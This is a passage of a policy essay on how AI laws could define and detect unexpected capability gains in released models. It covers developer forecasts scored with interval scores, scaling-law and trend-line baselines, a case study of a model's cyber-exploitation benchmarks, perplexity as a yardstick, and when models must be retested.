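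This definition has much of what a law on unexpected gains needs. It names the document that records the provider's expectations, and its second condition excludes surprises with no legal significance. But the assessment duty applies to high-risk systems rather than to general-purpose models as such, and the definition covers only changes to a system, not discoveries about an unchanged one.

A provider could also try to avoid new assessments by foreseeing almost everything. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act limits this by requiring technical documentation that describes the planned changes to the system and its performance, and the measures that will keep the system compliant. A provider that foresees more changes has more to demonstrate at the start. Illinois's SB 3444 creates the opposite incentive, since it waives its publication conditions for a developer that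 reasonably foresees no material difference.

### What the forecast would have to state

A forecast is testable only if it specifies the test, the scoring method, the period it covers, and the probability that the result will fall within a stated range. It must also specify whose results count. If it covers only the developer's reruns of its release test, the developer does not have to consider what users might achieve with better tools or more computing power.

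A law could instead require the developer to predict the highest score that any competent tester will get from any version on the market, using the tools and token budgets available to customers at the time. The developer would then have to consider new discoveries about existing versions as well as updates. Suppose its model managed two-hour cyberattacks at release. A careful developer would know from AISI's work that a larger token budget might produce a result several times as high, and would set its predicted range to allow for that. If it ignored this and forecast three hours, a later result of 14 hours would be a failure of prediction even though the model had not changed.

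The developer also has to file the forecast before it knows the test result. Under the Code, a company can update its framework whenever appropriate. If a reporting law let developers update forecasts the same way, a developer that measured 14 hours on Monday could file a new forecast of up to 20 hours on Tuesday and report nothing. The law should therefore compare each result with the forecast in force before the relevant testing began, including any preliminary runs. The developer could still revise its forecast, but the revision would apply only to later tests.

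No developer will forecast every capability of a general-purpose model. For a capability without a forecast, the law could use the score in the safety file as the baseline, or zero if the file has no score. Otherwise a developer could avoid reporting gains in its most worrying capability by leaving it out of the forecast.

### The incentive to forecast high or wide

A developer that forecasts a score between 0% and 100% will never have to report an unexpected gain. One that expects 40% but files a range of 60% to 80% will almost never have to. Neither is necessarily acting in bad faith. If a report brings questions from a regulator and bad press, a company's lawyers will advise it to file a wide or high forecast.

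People with nothing at stake tend to make the opposite mistake and give ranges that are too narrow. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people to forecast AI progress using 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true answer nine times out of ten. Respondents could have answered 0 to 100, but they chose such narrow ranges that, on a question about programming contests, at most half of them could be right whatever happened. He found similar overconfidence across all his questions. A reporting duty might correct a company's overconfidence but then lead it to give ranges that are too wide, based more on its dislike of filing reports than on its beliefs about the model.

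### Scoring the forecasts

A regulator can discourage both narrow and wide ranges with a formula called the interval score. For a range from *l* to *u* and a result *x*, the score is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × *d*

Here *d* is the distance by which *x* falls outside the range, or zero if it falls inside, and α is the stated chance of a result outside the range. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the score rises by one point for each point of width and by 20 for each point by which the result misses the range.

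If a developer forecasts a score of 30 to 50 on a cyber test and the model scores 45, the interval score is 20, the width of the range. If the model scores 60, the interval score is the width of 20 plus a penalty of 20 for each of the 10 points above the range, or 220. A forecast of 0 to 100 gets an interval score of 100 in both cases.

Under this formula, a developer minimizes its expected penalty by stating what it really believes. Raising the upper limit by one point always adds one point to the penalty, but removes 20 if the result turns out to be higher still. Raising the limit therefore lowers the expected penalty only while the chance of a higher result exceeds one in 20. The best upper limit leaves a 5% chance of a result above it, and by the same reasoning the best lower limit leaves a 5% chance of a result below it, so the developer does best by reporting the 90% interval it actually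 believes.

The table gives the average scores of a developer whose real beliefs follow a bell curve centred on 40, with a 5% chance of a result below 30 and a 5% chance of one above 50.

| Range the developer files | Average interval score | Chance of a result above the range |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 45 (too narrow) | 38 | 21% |
| 30 to 50 (honest) | 25 | 5% |
| 40 to 60 (too high) | 69 | Less than 0.1% |
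| 20 to 60 (too wide) | 40 | Less than 0.1% |
| 0 to 100 (evasive) | 100 | Practically zero |

These are averages, and a single score can be misleading. If the result is 60, for example, the honest developer scores 220 and the evasive one only 100. A regulator would need to average the scores over many forecasts, and even then one unexpectedly capable model could give a developer bad scores on a dozen related tests.

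The score will also influence developers only if it has consequences for them. The regulator could publish each developer's average, or require developers with poor averages to use their release tests as the baseline instead. Even so, a developer will weigh the score against the trouble of filing a report. If it considered a report as bad as 100 extra points, the best upper limit in the example would rise from 50 to about 53, and the chance of a report would fall from 5% to less than 2%. That distortion is tolerable, but it would grow if the law attached heavy penalties to reports, which is another reason to treat them as information rather than admissions of fault.

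For time horizons, a standard should score forecasts in doublings rather than hours, since a four-hour error matters far more for a two-hour forecast than for a 100-hour one. A forecast range of 4 to 16 hours is two doublings wide. If the result is 32 hours, one doubling above the range, the interval score is 2 for the width plus 20 for the miss, or 22.

### Making a high forecast trigger safeguards

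Scoring makes an inflated forecast embarrassing or inconvenient. A law could also make it expensive by requiring safeguards that would be adequate if the model reached the top of its forecast range. A developer that filed an upper limit of 24 hours for cyberattacks would have to protect the model from the start as though it could carry out 24-hour attacks. The developer could still inflate its forecast to avoid reports, but the public would at least have the safeguards required for that forecast.

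Measure 4.2 of the Code has a version of this rule. A company must act before proceeding if it is reasonably foreseeable that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, even if they are acceptable now. It may have to add safeguards or restrict the model's release. METR's template is more specific. Before *developing* a model that reaches its sample cyber tier, the company must have security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. A company can obey that rule only by predicting which model will reach the tier, because the weights already exist by the time it can confirm this with a test.

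In November 2026 Anthropic announced, on the basis of a forecast, that it had met one of the thresholds in its safety policy. The threshold concerns AI speeding up AI progress, and it applies whether Anthropic observes the speed-up or only expects it. In an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public, Anthropic said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

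Relying on expectations makes particular sense when AI is accelerating AI research, because the next model may arrive before anyone has finished measuring what the last one contributed, and safeguards that wait for the measurement will be late. The filing also shows that a company can say publicly that it expects to cross a safety threshold. But Anthropic both wrote the threshold and decided when it had met it. US securities law makes companies liable for material misstatements in an S-1, which gives them some reason to describe their expectations accurately. A forecast filed under an AI law would need a comparable penalty for deliberately false statements.

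Safeguards that depend on the forecast also give developers a new reason to forecast low. Suppose the safeguards for a model that can carry out attacks longer than eight hours cost $20 million, a report costs $1 million in staff time, and the developer sees a 30% chance that its model will pass eight hours. If it files an upper limit above eight hours, it pays $20 million. If it files a lower limit, it pays $21 million for the report and the safeguards, but only if the model passes eight hours, so its average cost is $6.3 million. A developer that considered only the money would file the lower limit.

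To make the two choices equally expensive, the law would have to add a penalty of about $46 million for each missed forecast. That is far above the $3 million maximum in New York and Illinois, and it would punish honest developers who were unlucky. It would be better to make the developer state the probability that its model will pass eight hours, and require the safeguards whenever that probability exceeds, say, 10%. The developer could still understate the probability, but that would be a specific false statement, which internal emails and test results might later expose. If the developer's record showed that events it gave a 5% chance happened a third of the time, the regulator could require safeguards at a lower stated probability.

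The law would also have to prevent developers from waiving the safeguards that a forecast triggers. Some companies' frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company considers advancing its models' capabilities because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe models. At a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). A developer that could invoke such a clause freely would lose little by forecasting high capabilities.

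### Whose expectation should count

Using the second baseline means assuming that the developer's expectation is the right one. Outsiders have less to gain from distorting a forecast, but recently they have been less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were generally a little too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone who assumed the leaders' six-month predictions would come true in six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

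Some forecasts were far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a math problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. He expected faster progress than most, but models had reached 94% by September 2026.

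A reporting law based on superforecasters' expectations would have counted many of the past 18 months' advances as unexpected, including some that developers had publicly predicted, while one based on company leaders' expectations would have counted very few. The leaders' record doesn't prove that developers should set the baseline, because progress rarely exceeds slightly optimistic forecasts, even if they are accurate enough for planning. The leaders were also speaking publicly, with products to sell and investors to impress, and they were predicting the whole industry's progress, not what users would get out of one model after its release.

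Whether a result counts as unexpected can depend even on which outside forecasts are used. Epoch AI compared another survey's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Todd's panel forecast was lower, even though it was for a year later. The survey's median was also fairly close on tests of programming and computer use, but it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Forecasters who are accurate in one subject may therefore be wrong in another, and this survey's worst error was on one of the capabilities that a reporting law would most need to cover.

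Todd says his forecasts were low because he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved. A regulator could find similar errors in a developer's forecasts if it had the reasoning as well as the numbers, so a reporting law should copy the Code's requirement to file assumptions.

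The developer's forecast has one clear advantage over an outsider's as the baseline. The developer chooses safeguards based on what it thinks the model can do, so if it is wrong about the model, the safeguards may be wrong too. A gain that surprises only superforecasters doesn't suggest a problem with the safeguards. The law should use the forecast the company files rather than the private opinions of its staff, because one engineer may have expected a gain that another didn't. It should also require a senior officer to sign the forecast and explain any conflict with what the company tells investors. For example, an executive who promises shareholders a model that can do a month's work alone would have to explain a filed forecast of eight hours.

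Outside forecasts could serve as a check on the developer's prediction. If a developer gives a 2% chance of passing a dangerous level and independent forecasters give 30%, the regulator has a reason to ask why before anything goes wrong. AI forecasting programs may soon make such forecasts cheap enough to obtain for every test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by an average of only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. The choice of programs still mattered, since a team of all 274 did much worse than the top ten.

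An outside forecaster, human or AI, usually lacks the developer's internal test results, so a disagreement doesn't show that the developer is wrong. The developer may know about a training method that failed, or one that worked unusually well. The regulator should ask the developer to explain a large gap between the two forecasts, and let it keep its own if it can support the number with evidence. If the evidence is weak, the regulator could instead use a statistical forecast fitted to the results of earlier models.

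## Trends and scaling forecasts as the baseline

The third baseline is a statistical forecast, which doesn't rely on what the developer says it expects. A gain is unexpected if the result is above the forecast range. The forecast can come from a scaling law, which is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error or score from training inputs such as computing power, or from a trend line, which predicts the score from the model's release date. If somebody else calculates the forecast from public results, the developer can't inflate it to avoid reporting a gain.

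### From computing power to loss

Forecasting a test score from computing power takes two steps. The first predicts the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, at the end of pretraining (the first large training run). Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula. In simpler notation, it is

*L* = *L*₀ + *a*/*N*^*x* + *b*/*D*^*y*

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data. *L*₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers find *L*₀, *a*, *b*, *x* and *y* by fitting the formula to a series of small training runs, then use the formula to predict the loss of a large run.

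Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. If the developer splits it optimally between parameters and data, the loss above *L*₀ is proportional to compute raised to the power −*xy*/(*x* + *y*). If *x* and *y* are both 0.3, that power is −0.15, so ten times as much compute removes about 29% of the loss above *L*₀.

This relationship has held over many orders of magnitude, but finding it takes careful work. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted it to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the scaling law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. They also warn that extrapolation compounds small errors. A regulator who relied on a developer's scaling law would therefore need to see the small training runs it was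 fitted to and how thoroughly the developer had tuned them.

### From loss to test scores

The second step converts the predicted loss into a score on a task. The usual choice is an S-shaped curve, which Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. It can be written as

Score = *c* + *g* / (1 + exp(*k*(*L* − *m*)))

*c* is the score of a model with very high loss, about what it would get by guessing. *g* is the most a model can gain above *c*, *m* is the loss at which it has made half of this gain, and *k* sets how steep the curve is.

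Where the curve is steep, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score. Suppose scores run from 0% to 100%, *m* is 0.80 and *k* is 50. A model with a loss of 0.84 would score 12%, and one with a loss of 0.80 would score 50%. A 5% error in the predicted loss could therefore cause an error of 38 percentage points in the predicted score.

The curve is often wrong too. Hu and colleagues fitted it to 66 tasks and gave it each model's true loss, so any error came from the second step. The average error was 3.56 percentage points. It was about four times as high for model families missing from the original data as for new runs of familiar models. A neural network that also used early scores from each training run cut the average error to 1.99 points. Its 80% prediction intervals, ranges that should each contain the future result with 80% probability, contained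 77.6% of the results. A reporting law needs forecasts that give such ranges. But the tests used standard benchmarks and mostly small models.

Some tasks have no stable curve to fit. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed models from two existing projects. Downstream tasks are those people care about, such as answering questions, rather than predicting text. Changing the training data, the text used to measure loss, or the task could change the scaling law, and a lower loss did not always bring better scores. Even with the data held constant, most tasks had no predictable law. Some scores rose and then fell, some showed no trend, and some jumped. The paper found that 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

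The 2025 analysis acknowledges that the two projects may share biases, and that better ways of measuring and fitting might solve the problem. It recommends that investigators check for predictable scaling in their own settings before relying on it. Similarly, a reporting law could require a regulator to show that past scores on a hacking test followed a scaling law before using one as the baseline for that test.

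The second step also fails when small models all score near zero, because there is no trend to extend. This is usual for the hardest and most dangerous tasks. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made the tasks easier by showing models part of a worked solution. Scores rose smoothly as the hints grew, so they could fit one formula to model size and hint level, then use it to predict a larger model's score with no hint. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

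In one test, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute as the largest model in their fit. The model scored 25.9% on a set of maths problems. The hinted forecast was within 3 percentage points of that score, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models missed by 13. Hinting requires a correct solution to each task. The designers of a simulated cyberattack normally know one, so the method might extend to cyber tests, but van Adrichem and colleagues tried it only on mathematics and expert knowledge.

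Loss at the end of pretraining also does not reflect post-training, which accounts for much of what recent models can do. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text and compared this with the models' ranking on six hard benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.81 when they instead ranked the models by how well they predicted the steps of expert solutions.

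### Upper limits and early signs

A forecaster can predict scores directly from compute, without using the loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this using about 5,000 existing evaluations of openly available models and 2,000 new ones. It estimates the score that 98% of models should not exceed for a given amount of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ operations, that score is 54% on a test of hard maths problems and 42% on one of graduate-level science questions.

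Like the forecasts in the Basel rule, the curve is an upper limit, so any score above it is a miss. The curve also accounts for post-training. Fine-tuning adds little compute, so a fine-tuned model that scores above the curve has outperformed almost every model built with the same compute.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by fitting the curve to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models on or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That is accurate for a forecast, but a regulator expecting reports on 2% of models could receive them on anywhere from 0% to 4%. On the maths test, the curve kept shifting upward as post-training improved, and in the earliest comparison, too many new models scored above the old curve.

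These comparisons were also fairly easy. Each later period lasted three months, and Zhang and colleagues checked only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered. A new frontier model may have used more compute than any model in the data, in which case the regulator has to extend the curve beyond the evidence.

Other researchers have tried to predict when a particular ability will appear during training. For *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 45 very small models on an artificial language. Thirty could learn to continue a repeated sequence, the same skill that Baherwani and colleagues found appearing at different times in similar models. The other 15 could not, because either their training text contained no repetition or they had too few layers.

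Howe watched for a known precursor, a component inside the model that attends to the previous token. It typically formed 975 training steps before the ability appeared, a lead of about 15% of the training run. Forecast windows 300 steps wide contained the time the ability appeared for all 15 models held back for testing. Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to two new setups, where the windows were right 10 out of 10 times and 9 out of 10 times, with no false alarms. A rule based on loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it mostly detected the ability as it appeared.

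The rule was fragile. In a second artificial language, where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the precursor appeared in all 10 models that could not learn the skill. Howe had to add a second signal to remove these false alarms. Changing the learning rate or the batch size (how much data the model processes at each step) also changed the delay by a factor of more than two. Howe limits the claim to small models and to named abilities with known precursors. Nobody has identified such a precursor for designing pathogens, and the method can't forecast an ability that nobody has named. It also forecasts only what happens during training, so it would not predict what users might discover after release.

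### Trend indices

Tracking a trend requires a measure that lasts longer than one benchmark. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch AI estimates the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

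Another measure is METR's time horizon, which is like AISI's but usually uses a 50% success rate instead of 80%, which gives a longer horizon for the same model. A law that used time horizons would therefore have to specify the success rate. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is four hours and 50 minutes. METR researcher David Rein explains the method in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026).

Whether progress appears to have sped up can depend on the measure. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up less, by 40%, from October 2024. When Epoch AI compared four metrics, it found an acceleration in three. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which was based on a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML. Models get five attempts and no outside tools on these tasks,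 and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. A model could therefore be ahead of the WeirdML trend but in line with the faster ECI trend.

Indices also need a steady supply of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they grew quickly.

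### Measuring how far a model is ahead of trend

Suppose an index has risen 15 points a year, and models typically land about 3 points above or below the trend line, a distance called the residual spread. A new model scores 8.75 points above the line. That is 0.58 years of growth (8.75/15), so the model has arrived seven months early. It is also 2.9 times the residual spread (8.75/3).

If the deviations followed a bell curve and the line were known exactly, a model would land that high only about 0.2% of the time. But the line is itself an estimate. With *n* earlier models and a residual spread of *s*, the standard error of the forecast is

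*s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*t* − *t̄*)²/Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²)

where *t* is the new model's release date, the *tᵢ* are the earlier dates and *t̄* is their average. The last term grows as the forecast moves further from the data. With 12 earlier models released at equal intervals and a forecast for the next in the series, the standard error is about 3.5 points rather than 3. The spread is also estimated from only 12 models, and allowing for that raises the chance of such a high score to about 1.6%.

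The same result can therefore count as unexpected or not, depending on the probability the law sets. In this example, 95% of new models should stay below a limit 6.4 points above the line, and 99% should stay below a limit 9.7 points above it. The model exceeds only the 95% limit.

A model's lead in months measures how much preparation time defenders have lost, while its distance above the line in spreads indicates whether the result could be ordinary variation. If the index rose 30 points a year, the same model would be only three and a half months early but still 2.9 spreads above the line. A standard could require a report when a model is both more than six months early and above the 95% limit, which would exclude long leads on noisy indices and short leads on precise ones.

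### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Forecasters had a real case to consider in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company described as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their systems. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests.

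Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a special version of the ECI and fitted a straight line to results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

If a law set a six-month margin, the estimate for Mythos Preview would be above it, although the estimate's interval begins well below six months. Anthropic would not have had to report if the law required a report only when the data proved that the excess was above the margin. If the developer instead had to show that the excess was probably below the margin, Anthropic would have had to report and OpenAI would not, because GPT-5.5's interval ends at five months.

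The two models had looked alike for two reasons. First, some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners. A reporting law would have to identify the exact version tested. Second, both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks. The gap became clear only after other researchers released harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which require a model to turn known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI published its estimate in June, two months after the partners received the model. A trend rule based only on the older benchmarks might not have required a report.

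The index also combined scores that were measured in different ways. Epoch AI had to take some scores from published graphs and others from the developers' own documents. Some tests allowed one attempt per task, while others counted the best of 8 or more. ExploitGym includes flaws that probably can't be exploited in the required way, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the highest possible score, though it found that this choice had little effect on its results. Mythos Preview was the only model that had completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The index left this result out because AISI had not published the average number of steps, which the index needed. A regulator can accept such compromises in research, but a company facing a legal duty would contest them, so an official index would need scores from the same test under the same conditions.

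Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws is much better established than its skill at finding them. Epoch AI found no suitable benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted serious flaws recorded in the software of 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Much of this apparent break in the trend may be due to the size of the search budget rather than a more capable model. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, which had already been heavily checked, including by other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools at finding problems.

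Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting software flaws, but that its advance in finding them was unclear. A law that set a single trend for "cyber capability" would combine the two skills. Using a count of real-world discoveries as the trend would also be a mistake, because the count rises with spending on the search.

Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend also depends on what the forecaster already knew about the model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that it did not break the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models, although he says the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in itself. A gain that comes from a large increase in size is unexpected under a trend over time, but a scaling law includes size as an input and predicts the better score. The trend over time is more useful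 for public safety because attackers benefit from a better model whether or not its size explains the improvement.

### Frozen and refitted lines

A regulator also has to decide whether to update the trend line when new models come out. METR's original trend had time horizons doubling every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares that trend with four later models, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and finds each of them one to three months ahead, which means they handled tasks 10% to 35% longer than predicted. After four such results, another would hardly be a surprise, but a line that is never updated can keep triggering reports.

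Refitting the line after each release has the opposite problem. Suppose an index has risen 15 points a year, with one new model each quarter falling exactly on the line. The rate then doubles permanently to 30 points a year. One regulator keeps the old line, and another refits it before each release using the eight most recent models. The law requires a report when a model is more than 7 points above the line.

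| Quarter after progress doubles | Points above the frozen line | Points above the refitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 18.8 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 22.5 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 26.3 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 30.0 | 0.0 |

The frozen line triggers a report in every quarter after the first. The refitted line never triggers one, even though after two years the models are two years ahead of the old trend. Each fast result raises the next forecast, and by the eighth quarter the line fully reflects the faster pace. A law that used the refitted line would therefore produce no reports in the worst case for public safety, in which all models start improving faster and keep doing so.

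A regulator could keep both lines for different purposes. The refitted line would identify any model that stands out from its contemporaries, and that model's developer would have to report. The frozen line would show whether the whole field had advanced beyond the assumptions behind existing safeguards. If, say, three models in a row exceeded the frozen line, the regulator would have to publish a finding that the trend had changed, review the safeguards, and only then adopt a new frozen line. The regulator would be responsible for responding to a general acceleration because no single developer caused it.

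The result also depends on which models the trend line is fitted to. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the ECI's acceleration in 2024 reflected a speedup at OpenAI. On this account, each company sped up once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, when its models' pace of improvement roughly doubled. Anthropic's acceleration would look partly like catching up against a line fitted to the industry's best models, but it would be a clear break from a line fitted to Anthropic's own models.

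An industry trend line therefore favours companies that are behind. A company whose models had long been far below the leaders could make a sudden, unplanned leap to the industry average without having to report it, even though its safeguards might be designed for a much weaker model. A trend line based on the company's own models would show the leap, but it would use fewer models and so have wider prediction intervals.

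People can fit different trend lines to the same models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's capability index with several other lines. One that jumped at Mythos and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted the points quite well. There are too few models to tell which line is right. Outsiders could not check much further, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A law that used a trend as its baseline would need to specify the models, the starting date and the fitting method in advance, and require the data to be public or at least available to the regulator.

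### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that avoids many of the problems with benchmarks. Jakub Pachocki (2026), its chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss from the first step of a scaling forecast. Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes mainly from training it to predict text, and that most other methods then harness that intelligence. He wanted the measure to inform shared safety standards, including limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

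OpenAI published its own log-perplexity figures, measured on text it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

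Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lowered it as much as more than five years at the old rate. A standard scaling law would have suggested a slowdown.

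The reason for the break affects where a regulator should draw the next trend line. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes much of the break to OpenAI catching up. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall will end, and a regulator who extended the new line would expect too much progress and miss later surprises. If AI-assisted research caused the break, the new line might predict too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a third possibility, that the shape is partly an artefact of measurement. He doubts this, but notes that OpenAI has changed how its models divide text into tokens and acknowledges that it has little held-out text.

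The capability indices did not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that differences in how well models use extra output tokens might explain the discrepancy. No explanation has been confirmed, and the same models can be far ahead of one trend while on schedule by another.

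Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its answers. Developers can shift the number by changing how they organise training or format the test. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Because each company measures loss on its own code, outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the levels.

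Kaplan's examples support the first objection. They use Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Approximate pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Someone forecasting from loss alone would have expected o3 to be about as capable as GPT-4o and less capable than GPT-4.5. Instead, o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o and 12 above GPT-4.5. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss as each other, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

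Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress perplexity misses. Among reasoning models with public weights, ECI scores at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as scores at the leading edge, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the most advanced private models. If it does, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

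Pachocki and Kaplan were discussing limits on new models. For released models, neither pretraining loss nor training compute works as a reporting trigger, because neither changes when users get more out of the model. Loss is more useful before release, because a developer knows it before post-training begins. If it is well below the trend, the developer has an early reason to raise its forecasts for dangerous capabilities and plan more demanding tests. A normal loss would not justify less demanding tests, since o3's loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's even though o3 was more capable.

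## When a released model must be tested again

All three baselines must be compared with a later result, which requires testing the model again. If a law sets the baseline and the margin but doesn't say when the model must be retested, a developer could test it once, at release, and never have to file a report.

The EU's Code of Practice uses "trigger points" to determine when a model must be tested again. Measure 1.2, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to run light evaluations at appropriate trigger points throughout a model's life. Each signatory chooses its own trigger points and must justify them in its framework. It can define them by time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute or "affordances", which include the tools a model can use. Depending on the results, the signatory may have to test more widely or repeat the full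 risk assessment.

The Code exempts these light tests from its elicitation standards, which makes them practical to run often. But a quick test with a small token budget will miss gains that appear only with a large one. A law could require even light tests to use the tools and token budget that ordinary customers have.

### Elapsed time

Testing at fixed intervals works even if nobody has noticed a change. It catches improvements that build up outside the company, such as better prompts, new public software and cheaper tokens. But if a developer tests every six months and a gain can appear at any time, the gain goes unmeasured for three months on average and six at worst, plus the time the test takes.

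Shorter intervals can make the tests worse. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for tests every three months. A year later, the company found that it had finished its latest round three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Its log of policy updates records both lapses and its decision to extend the interval to six months to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). A law could use two intervals, with a light test every month or two and a thorough one every six months.

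The Code requires companies to give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. A company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model is due on the market within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

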